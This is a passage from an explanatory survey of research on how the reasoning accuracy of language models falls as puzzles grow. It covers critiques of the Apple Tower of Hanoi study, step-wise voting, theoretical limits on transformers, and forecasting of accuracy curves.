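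In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that the first wrong move came early, at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks. A model that cuts its answer short leaves the list of moves incomplete, but the moves it does list can still be correct. The early errors are therefore good evidence that the output limit did not cause the collapse, though some models may also have shortened their answers.

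Two later studies changed how the model gave its moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked for only a fixed number of moves at a time and tested puzzles with 3 to 10 disks, ten times each. The model still wrote more text as the number of disks rose, as long as it could solve the puzzle. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), the model moved one disk at a time by calling a tool, so it never had to write out a complete list of moves.

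Lawsen's second objection, that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, is correct. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a three-person boat without breaking the rules, but the Apple study included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as wrong. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the test to five pairs or fewer. However, accuracy collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved even with a two-person boat. The impossible puzzles therefore extended the part of the curve where accuracy is zero but did not cause the collapse.

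Lawsen also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while Blocks World can require search. The original Blocks World prompt required the fewest possible moves, although the simulator accepted longer solutions. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding any solution. The revised paper's prompt requires only a sequence of moves.

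Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, to test whether they knew the method without making them list every move. The models wrote the program with high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that the models knew the method. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't show that a model can reason through the steps.

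To test whether random sampling caused the collapse, they also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness. Its accuracy still collapsed, and in the Tower of Hanoi it collapsed one disk earlier. This doesn't rule out compounding errors, because a model can make mistakes without random sampling. Also, because the Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position for each number of disks, a model at temperature zero should give nearly the same answer every time. Its score at each size will then be close to either 0 or 100%, so any drop in accuracy has to be abrupt.

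### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports completing a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves by making each move more reliable. A puzzle with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model working alone would have almost no chance of getting them all right, even if it had a 99.99% chance of getting each one right.

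The MAKER system makes a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call includes only the information needed for that move, so the text does not grow and the model doesn't see a long record of earlier answers. The system discards replies with warning signs such as the wrong format, because they may contain other mistakes too. It keeps asking for the same move until one answer has k more votes than any other.

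If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, it wins the vote with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table shows what this means for a model with a step reliability of only 0.99.

| Required lead (k) | Error rate after voting | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Almost 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
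| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Sampling answers until one leads by four votes takes only slightly more than four calls per move on average, because most votes agree. This voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. If the model makes the same mistake on a particular move most of the time, adding votes makes that mistake more likely to win.

Voting helps much less when a model writes a complete solution each time. Sinha and colleagues found that taking the majority answer to their addition task only slightly increased the length of the tasks that models could complete. If most complete answers contain an error, there may be no correct majority. MAKER votes on every move, so it removes an error before the next move depends on it.

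Meyerson and colleagues used relatively small models without a reasoning mode. Their result shows that a collapse at 8 or 9 disks doesn't have to mean that a model can't make the individual moves. It doesn't show that a model could have organized the work by itself, because the researchers defined the steps in advance and ordinary software managed the votes.

### Lost state and broken rules

A model can also fail because it loses track of the puzzle's current state. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a seven-disk Hanoi puzzle attempted by Qwen3-4B in its standard mode. The first 22 moves were correct, but move 23 was an illegal move of disk 5 from peg A to peg C. In the shortest solution, which the model had followed for at least its first eight moves, disk 5 reaches peg C at move 16, and disk 1 moves at move 23. The model continued with invalid moves, and its output declared the puzzle finished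 at move 63, which is the minimum number of moves for six disks; seven disks require at least 127.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reports similar errors in newer models. The study tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, each with five or six levels of difficulty. The puzzles included the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku, Boolean satisfiability and Rubik's Cube. In long sequences of moves, models tried to move disks that weren't on top of a stack or undid their own progress. In puzzles with many conditions, they often stated the rules correctly and then broke them, for example by repeating a digit in Sudoku.

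GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all items and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, but the models ranked differently on different puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved satisfiability problems at every level up to the sixth, while most other models began to fail at the third. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth level of Rubik's Cube.

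Averaged over all models and puzzles, accuracy fell most between the third and fourth levels. The size of this drop is hard to interpret because the researchers chose how much harder to make each level, and the paper doesn't give the number of attempts per level. Their definition of collapse also includes answers that were incomplete or unreadable when the token budget ran out. They set the budget high enough for the easier levels and kept it the same for harder ones, so some of these failures may come from the output limit.

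Accuracy can fall abruptly even when a model follows the right algorithm with a constant error rate. Utsho and colleagues' formula for the Tower of Hanoi produces such a fall, because it gives the probability of success as p raised to the number of moves, where p is the chance of getting each move right. This contradicts their proposal that accuracy should fall gradually if models carry out an algorithm and abruptly if they rely on pattern matching.

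Malek and colleagues used tasks that are tedious but not difficult for people. In one, the model must pick which of four ways of assigning true or false to the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula branches like a tree, so each extra level can double the number of parts to evaluate. The table shows accuracy for formulas with up to eight different variables.

| Maximum depth | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
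|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 98% | 97% | 68% |
| 8 | 80% | 78% | 28% | 45% |
| 12 | 43% | 38% | 38% | 35% |

At a depth of eight, Claude, which ran without its reasoning mode, already scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Malek and colleagues attribute part of the decline to accumulated errors, but they also saw models try to rule out options with shortcuts instead of evaluating the formula. These shortcuts work on small formulas but often fail on large ones, so they can cause a sudden drop even if the model makes no mistake in any individual step.

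On travel-planning tasks, some models tried a few routes and then answered that no solution existed. Others made up connections or prices that met the conditions. With 20 cities on the map, DeepSeek-R1 solved 55% of the problems that required visiting five cities and 5% of those that required visiting eight. A problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was right. Each percentage is based on only 20 problems, but the 95% confidence intervals (34% to 74% and 1% to 24%) do not overlap.

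Another experiment lengthened word problems without adding steps to their solutions. The problems were about people who own and exchange things, and the models solved them with or without 60 irrelevant sentences. The extra sentences lowered DeepSeek-R1's average score over four versions of the task from 68% to 39%, and o1's from 45% to 36%. A model's reliability at each step therefore depends on what else is in the text.

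Accuracy also depends on how the variables are named. When asked to choose the negation of a logical formula, both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the deepest formulas if the variables had random 20-character names instead of single letters. The models sometimes shortened the long names and then mixed them up.

Malek and colleagues also cite poor state tracking as a reason models do worse when counting several words at once than when counting one. On longer paragraphs, GPT-4o's score fell from 100% with one word to 30% with six. But counting six words also gives a model six chances to make a mistake, so the drop could come from poor state tracking, compounding errors, or both.

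### Telling the explanations apart

Scoring every step gives the most direct evidence of why accuracy falls. An evaluator can estimate step reliability on small puzzles and use it to predict scores on larger ones. For the Tower of Hanoi, a model that succeeds in half its attempts with 7 disks should succeed in about 25% with 8 and 6% with 9. Lower scores would mean that each step becomes less reliable as the puzzle grows, or that the model has changed its method.

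The evaluator can also stop the model partway through a problem, give it the correct position and ask for the next move. If the model succeeds from there but failed at the same point in its own solution, it had probably lost track of the position. Sun and colleagues did a similar test on Corr2Cause by replacing a model's graph with the correct one.

**Changing the output budget** tests for a length limit. If the limit causes the collapse, a larger budget should make the collapse start at a larger puzzle size. The shift would be small in the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the length of the answer, so doubling the budget would allow only one more disk. Evaluators should also separately count wrong moves, answers cut off by the limit, and answers the model shortened without reaching the limit.

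Letting a model write code shows whether it knows a method that it can't carry out reliably by writing out each move. The standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a poor choice for this test because the program that solves it is so well known. Starting from a random legal arrangement of the disks would be better, since the usual program assumes that all the disks start on one peg.

Checking that every item has a solution is often easy. River Crossing with six pairs has 12 people and a boat, each on one of two banks, so a program has to search at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements. In puzzles about measuring water with two jugs, a target can be measured exactly when it is no larger than the bigger jug and is a multiple of the greatest common divisor of the two capacities. Jugs of 6 and 9 liters cannot measure 4 liters, for example, because every amount they can produce is a multiple of 3. If a test includes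 impossible items on purpose, its answer format must let the model answer that there is no solution.

The program that marks the answers also needs checking. In Checker Jumping, a checker may jump only over a checker of the other color. The marking procedure that Utsho and colleagues published checks that there is a checker to jump over but not its color, so it would accept some illegal solutions. A marking error may also explain a result that Malek and colleagues report. In the test on negating formulas, DeepSeek-R1 scored 15% on the simplest formulas with single-letter names, below the 25% expected from guessing, but 82% on the most complex. Greater difficulty can't explain a score that rises with complexity, so an evaluator would need to read the model's answers to find the cause.

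## Whether the curves show a limit on reasoning

Researchers have used falling accuracy curves to support three claims of very different strength:

- This model fails at this size under this set-up.
- Every model of this kind must fail at some size.
- Models do not reason at all.

Showing that one model has a reasoning limit requires a test with enough solvable problems, correct marking and an output limit that leaves room for the answer. Showing that every model has such a limit requires a proof, because an experiment covers only the models and problem sizes tested. A falling curve doesn't show that models do not reason, since a solver who reasons but occasionally makes mistakes also does worse on larger problems. That claim requires evidence about how the models reach their correct answers.

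### What a model can compute in one pass

Most current language models are transformers, which send text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer processes every position in the text at the same time, so longer text increases the computation in each layer but not the number of layers.

This makes one pass similar to a shallow circuit. A circuit combines true and false values through simple gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates between an input and the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length. These circuits use "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates, where a majority gate outputs true when more than half of its inputs are true.

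Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that anything a transformer computes in one pass is in TC⁰, assuming that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

Some simple tasks are probably outside TC⁰, such as working out the final order of five differently colored cups in a row after a list of rearrangements carried out one after another. A model that writes down the order after each rearrangement only has to apply one at a time, while a model that must answer at once has to combine the whole list in a fixed number of layers.

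*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses this five-object problem to show that no transformer of fixed depth can reliably follow certain chains of links in one step. A single-layer transformer can follow them by writing out the steps. The first result depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper as the input grows. The conjecture was widely believed but unproved when the paper appeared in January 2026.

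A proof that no shallow circuit solves every item doesn't imply a low score, because a circuit might fail on only a tiny fraction of items. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy any shallow circuit can reach. For a version of the cup problem with 60 permitted rearrangements, the paper cites a proof that the ceiling approaches the guessing rate of 1 in 60 as the list grows. This result also depends on the conjecture, because shallow circuits could solve the problem exactly if the two classes were the same.

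Their experiments show the predicted collapse in accuracy. They trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote the running result after each step solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those results. Models that had to answer without writing running results did well on short lists, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Models with more layers could handle longer lists before this happened.

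The theory does not give the problem size at which a model will fail. It covers all sufficiently long inputs, and how long they must be depends on the model. With six variables, Corr2Cause has only finitely many items, and a large enough shallow circuit could store all the answers, so the theorem alone does not imply a collapse at six variables.

### How written working changes the limit

Every token that a model writes becomes input to the next pass, so 1,000 tokens of working give the model 1,000 passes in sequence. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, restate what Merrill and Sabharwal proved about the effect. Let r(n) be the number of tokens of working on an input of length n. Then, leaving out logarithmic factors:

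TIME(r(n)) ⊆ CoT(r(n)) ⊆ TIME(r(n)² + n²)

TIME(t) is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. CoT(r) is the set that some transformer can solve with about r tokens of intermediate reasoning. The first half of the formula means that a transformer can imitate a computer step for step. The second half limits which problems a transformer can solve with a given number of tokens. With n² tokens, for example, no transformer can solve a problem for which every program needs n⁵ steps.

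Le and colleagues prove that even slightly more working lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. For any reasonable r(n) that is at least n, and any positive ε, some problems need more than r(n) tokens but no more than r(n)^(1+ε). The proof has two stages:

1. The formula puts everything in CoT(r) within TIME(r³). A classical theorem shows that TIME(r⁹) contains problems outside TIME(r³), and a transformer can solve those with about r⁹ tokens. Raising the length of the working to the ninth power therefore helps.
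2. Adding blank symbols to an input makes it longer without making the problem harder, so the same working is shorter relative to the input. If a small increase in working never helped, this padding shows that the next small increase wouldn't help either. Repeating the argument up to the ninth power would contradict the first stage.

No fixed amount of working is therefore enough for every problem. A product with a maximum text length must also fail once the problem no longer fits within that length. But if the working can grow with the problem, these theorems don't rule out a transformer that solves one kind of problem at every size.

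For example, the PC algorithm can judge the direct-cause claims in Corr2Cause in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the premise, so some transformer could judge them correctly at every N, given enough working. The proof does not show that training would find such a transformer.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers know few lower bounds on how much working a task requires. It lists 2025 results showing that transformers whose attention reads from exactly one position at a time need working at least proportional to the length of the input to multiply, find a median, or decide whether a string has an odd number of ones.

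For the same transformers, deciding whether one point leads to another in a graph without cycles requires at least about |E| × log |V| tokens, where |E| is the number of arrows and |V| the number of points. With 1,000 arrows and 500 points, this is about 9,000 tokens, up to a constant factor. Transformers with other types of attention may need fewer. For instance, shallow circuits with majority gates can check whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, so the 2023 theorem doesn't rule out a transformer that does this without writing out intermediate steps.

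If a task needs more written steps as it grows, a model that stops writing more must eventually fail. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, so those models may have written too little to solve the puzzles, well before they reached any limit on what a transformer can do.

### Roy and Parbhoo's theorem

Roy and Parbhoo propose a limit specific to causal questions. They argue that ordinary training, preference training and examples in the prompt all produce models that can't separate nearly identical cases. Their theorem is:

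s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ≤ B × κ × √(2δ)

- s(x, y⁺) and s(x, y⁻) are the model's scores for the right and wrong answers to the same prompt, x.
- B is an upper limit on the overall size of the learned weights.
- κ is an upper limit on the size of the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer.
- δ measures how far apart the two representations are in direction, with 0 meaning that they point the same way.

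If B and κ are both 1, the margin is at most 0.2 when δ is 0.02, and at most 0.02 when δ is 0.0002. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/N², because the two cases differ in a smaller share of the text when the premises are longer. The largest possible margin then shrinks in proportion to 1/N. It would fall to a quarter of its size between 6 and 24 variables, which is a gradual decline rather than a collapse. The right answer also needs only a slightly higher score to be chosen, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

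**The theorem covers only lazily trained models.** Lazy training changes the weights so little that the model's internal representations stay practically the same. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that networks have to leave this regime to learn new representations, so the theorem applies to a fine-tuned model only to the extent that its training was lazy. The theorem also assumes that the working for the right and wrong answers differs only at the end. If a reasoning model drew a different graph halfway through, the two texts would be much less similar.

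The proof has a gap because its last step holds only if the two representations are equally large. If they point in the same direction but have sizes 1 and 0.5, then δ is 0 and the theorem implies that the scores are equal. But the representations differ by 0.5, so the scores can differ by up to 0.5 × B.

The argument that δ is small would apply far beyond causal questions. Roy and Parbhoo bound δ by twice the share of tokens that differ. If a yes-or-no question follows a 10,000-token story, the two possible answers differ in about one token, so δ would be at most 0.0002. The theorem would then imply that every yes-or-no question about a long text is nearly impossible to answer with a clear margin. This would include the questions in their own method, which asks the model yes-or-no questions about interventions after the same kind of premise. The texts overlap just as much there, although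 Roy and Parbhoo argue that the answers remain easy to separate.

Roy and Parbhoo's main illustration doesn't fit Corr2Cause. It compares the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ with the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃. The two graphs are in the same equivalence class, so they have the same premise, but Roy and Parbhoo write that they are not equivalent and require opposite labels. The answer in Corr2Cause depends on the whole class, so "V₁ directly causes V₂" is labeled "no" for both graphs.

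Premises that differ by only a few words can require different answers. When A and B both correlate with C, "A directly causes C" follows if A and B are independent, but not if they are independent only given C. However, the theorem compares two answers to one prompt, and these are two different prompts, so it gives little reason to think that the curves on Corr2Cause show a limit on every model.

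### Where particular models fail

Evidence for failures of individual models is much stronger. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find a path between two points in generated graphs. It measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of outward search needed to identify the right first step. A long chain without branches has a lookahead of just 1, because there is only one way to go.

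On the hard graphs of NLGraph, an older test, o3-mini found 99% of the paths and DeepSeek-R1 found 96%. The average lookahead on those graphs was below about 1.8. On the new graphs, with lookaheads from 2 to 800, accuracy dropped when the lookahead reached around 100 to 200, and sooner when the starting point had more branches. The researchers tested the full o3 model only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it found 10% of the paths when the starting point had two branches and none when it had more.

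Each combination of lookahead and branches had only ten graphs. The 95% interval is 0 to 28% for a score of 0 out of 10, and 2% to 40% for 1 out of 10. The exact point where accuracy collapses is therefore uncertain, but the fall in accuracy appears across many neighboring combinations.

The reasoning models rarely reached their output limits and, as in the Apple study, tended to write less on the hardest problems. In 15 of 20 traces in which R1 wrongly reported that there was no path, it had overlooked a listed arrow. Accuracy also fell on long chains without branches, but it was nearly perfect when the prompt listed the arrows in path order. Much of the difficulty thus came from finding the next arrow in a long, jumbled list.

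Rameshkumar and colleagues then rewrote the graphs as facts of the form "if someone is X, then they are Y" and asked only for the next step of a proof. The accuracy of R1 and o3 began to collapse at lookaheads between 10 and 64. It leveled off at about 50% with two branches and about 25% with four branches, as expected from guessing.

A later study shows that this is not a limit on all transformers. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve a modified version of the proof task without writing out intermediate steps. They raised the maximum lookahead in stages, and Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads up to 256. When it was trained with the same amount of compute but with all difficulties mixed from the start, it reached about 45%, roughly the same as guessing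 between two branches.

The comparison with R1 and o3 is uneven because Qwen3-0.6B was trained on this exact type of problem. But it shows that a much smaller transformer can go well past the point where those two models failed.

In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models random statements that pairs of variables are equal, then asked whether two particular variables must be equal. An item's depth is the length of the shortest chain of statements connecting the two variables. The table gives error rates for problems with 144 variables.

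| Depth | DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | about 0.01% |
| 2 | 58% | not stated |
| 3 | 85% | 0.04% |
| 7 | not stated | 0.78% |

Random yes-or-no answers would be wrong half the time, so V3.2's 85% error rate is worse than random, though Zheng and colleagues describe it as nearly random. The correct answer to every item with a depth is yes, because a chain connects the variables, so V3.2 answered no 85% of the time. It seems to have looked for a direct statement that the variables were equal and assumed they were unequal if it found none.

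Looking only for direct statements could also explain why V3.2 made the most errors at the density of statements where random graphs usually become fully connected. At that density, nearly every pair is connected but few pairs have a direct statement, so a program that looked only for direct statements would also make most of its errors there. Zheng and colleagues instead attribute the peak in errors to the complexity of the structure.

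The theorem about one pass doesn't explain a failure at two steps, because a shallow circuit can check a two-step chain by testing all variables at once for one that equals both ends. V3.2's peak error rate was about 1% with its reasoning mode on, compared with over 90% with it off. With reasoning mode off, V3.2 made fewer errors when the prompt described the same problem as one about connections in a graph.

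Models that score alike on an easy test can fail at very different levels of difficulty. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write, check and repair proofs, which a program then marked. Many of the 15 tasks were short enough to fit on a few pages. On a basic proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%, although the three score within four points of each other on MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems. On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini scored 6%. No model had solved the most difficult tasks by May 2026.

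### Whether newer models shift the curve or flatten it

An evaluator can compare curves by the problem size at which accuracy drops below 50% and by the slope at that point. If guessing is right half the time, accuracy may never drop below 50%, so a better marker is 75%, which is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

The crossing point depends on both the model and the test. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025) tested R1 on questions about connections and shortest paths. R1's average F1 was above 0.7 on graphs with 10 points and below 0.2 on graphs with 40. An updated R1 in the study by Zheng and colleagues had an error rate of at most about 3.4% on yes-or-no questions about connections among 144 variables. Part of the difference comes from the scoring and the newer version, so neither result gives R1's limit on graphs in general.

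A better model can shift the curve or flatten it, depending on what the horizontal axis measures. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.999 instead of 0.99 reaches any given accuracy at about ten times as many steps. Its curve is therefore about ten times as wide when plotted against the number of steps, and the slope at 50% accuracy is about a tenth as steep. If the axis instead measures the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the curve keeps its slope and moves about three disks to the right.

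The logic grid puzzles of Lin and colleagues provide a real comparison. Here a puzzle's size is the base-10 logarithm of its number of possible states, so a puzzle with 1,000 states has size 3. The estimates use the midpoint of each group's size range for all the puzzles in that group.

| Model | Size at 50% accuracy | Fall at that point (points per unit of size) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.2 | 22 |
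| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.5 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.9 | 8 |
| o1 | 12.4 | 6 |

The crossing point is about 3.5 times as high for o1 as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the slope is about 3.5 times gentler, so o1's curve is close to a stretched copy of Claude's. More reliable steps would have this effect if the number of steps grows in proportion to this measure of size. The estimates come from only four broad groups of puzzles, so they are too rough to detect a small change in shape.

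Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's skeleton scores on Corr2Cause suggest a smaller difference. GPT-4o mini's score falls to 50% at five variables, where it loses about 41 points per added variable. LLaMA 3.3 70B reaches 50% at about 5.3 variables and loses 42 points per added variable. GPT-4o still scored 54% at six variables, down 28 points from five. Three problem sizes are too few to tell whether one model's curve is another's moved to higher variable counts or stretched so that it falls more slowly.

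The strongest models often don't reach the problem size at which they would fail half the time within the tested range. R1's error rate on the equal-variables task is still below 1% at depth 7, so the data don't show where that size is or how steep the curve is there.

### How far a curve can be extrapolated

Forecasts of accuracy can be far off even when only one variable is added. If GPT-4o had been as accurate on each pair of variables at N = 6 as it was at N = 5, it would have got 74% of skeletons right instead of 54%. The same forecast gives 51% for LLaMA 3.3 70B, which scored 22%, and 35% for GPT-4o mini, which scored 10%.

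Forecasts for greater depths depend heavily on the formula used to extrapolate. R1's error rate on the equal-variables task rose from 0.04% at depth 3 to 0.78% at depth 7. If the error rate per step were constant, the overall rate would have only slightly more than doubled. Zheng and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. An exponential curve through these two points roughly doubles with each step and reaches about 67% at depth 13, while a straight line reaches 1.9%. Only a test with deeper items could show which forecast is closer.

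Huang and colleagues tested their forecasts against data they had set aside. They fitted curves to the growth in achieved lookahead, the highest level that a model mastered during training, as computing increased. One formula, a power law, grows without limit. The other, a saturating exponential, levels off at a ceiling. For Qwen3-0.6B, with C as the amount of computing in PFLOPs (a unit of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations), the two fitted formulas are:

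- Power law: L = 1.03 × C^0.390
- Saturating exponential: L = 324 × (1 − exp(−(C / 770,000)^0.547))

At 300,000 PFLOPs, the formulas give lookaheads of about 141 and 146, and the model reached 145. At 10 million PFLOPs, they give about 550 and 320. Curves that agree closely over the observed range can therefore imply very different limits.

To choose between the two formulas, the researchers fitted each to the first 70% of a training run and predicted the rest. For Pythia-1.4B, the typical error was 0.7 levels of lookahead for the formula with a ceiling and 16.1 for the one without. For Qwen3-0.6B, the errors were 17.1 and 23.9, so neither formula predicted well.

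The estimated ceilings were 51, 82 and 235 for Pythia models with 0.41, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The estimate for the middle model is better supported than the one for the largest. The middle model had already reached 75, while the largest had reached only 133, so its estimate depends more on the formula. Qwen3-0.6B had an estimated ceiling of 324, or 120 when trained from random weights. Each ceiling is specific to a model and the way it was trained, and applies to answers without written working.

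An evaluator can do the same check with problem size by leaving out the groups with the largest problems, predicting their scores from the other groups, and comparing the predictions with the actual scores. Accurate predictions justify confidence in forecasts only for somewhat larger problems tested with the same prompt, scoring and reasoning budget.

More computation can also move the curve. Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested models on rules for strings of symbols, at four levels that require increasingly powerful kinds of memory. One rule allows only strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Accuracy fell at the higher levels, but additional computation kept improving it, with "no hard ceiling". Reliable performance would have required an impractical amount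 of computation, so the researchers attribute the failures to inefficiency rather than an absolute limit.

The large commercial models in the path, equal-variables and proof tests came out no later than May 2026, so their curves don't show where the strongest models of late 2026 fail.

### Whether models reason at all

A model may rely on memorized answers or surface clues, or it may carry out the right steps with occasional mistakes. To tell which, researchers have to change something that would affect only one of the two, such as the names of the variables, a single clause in a formula or the model's written working.

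He and colleagues erased the written reasoning of open reasoning models before the models answered. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Finished reasoning often contains the answer, so this drop doesn't by itself show that the models needed every step. When the researchers kept only the first part of the reasoning, the remaining accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. Shuffling the sentences didn't lower accuracy, while shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did.

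Tasks with a known accuracy ceiling give clearer evidence. He and colleagues prove that if a model scores above the ceiling, no shallow computation could have produced its written working, even approximately. The tokens must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input. The researchers' small transformers score above the ceiling on the cup problem, so they were carrying out a long series of dependent steps. Without their written working, the open reasoning models' accuracy also fell to the level of guessing on a version of the problem in words.

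Models can still reason inconsistently. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often wrote proofs containing a wrong step, yet rejected the same step when given it on its own. Such a model can apply the relevant rule when checking a single step but fails to apply it when writing a proof.

Part of the disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. If it means working through dependent steps to reach an answer that isn't immediately available, some models reason on some tasks. A stricter definition requires applying a method correctly at every problem size, and a collapse in accuracy is evidence that a model does not do this. But that definition would also exclude the crowd workers in the CLUTRR study, who got about half of the longer family stories wrong when they had to hurry.
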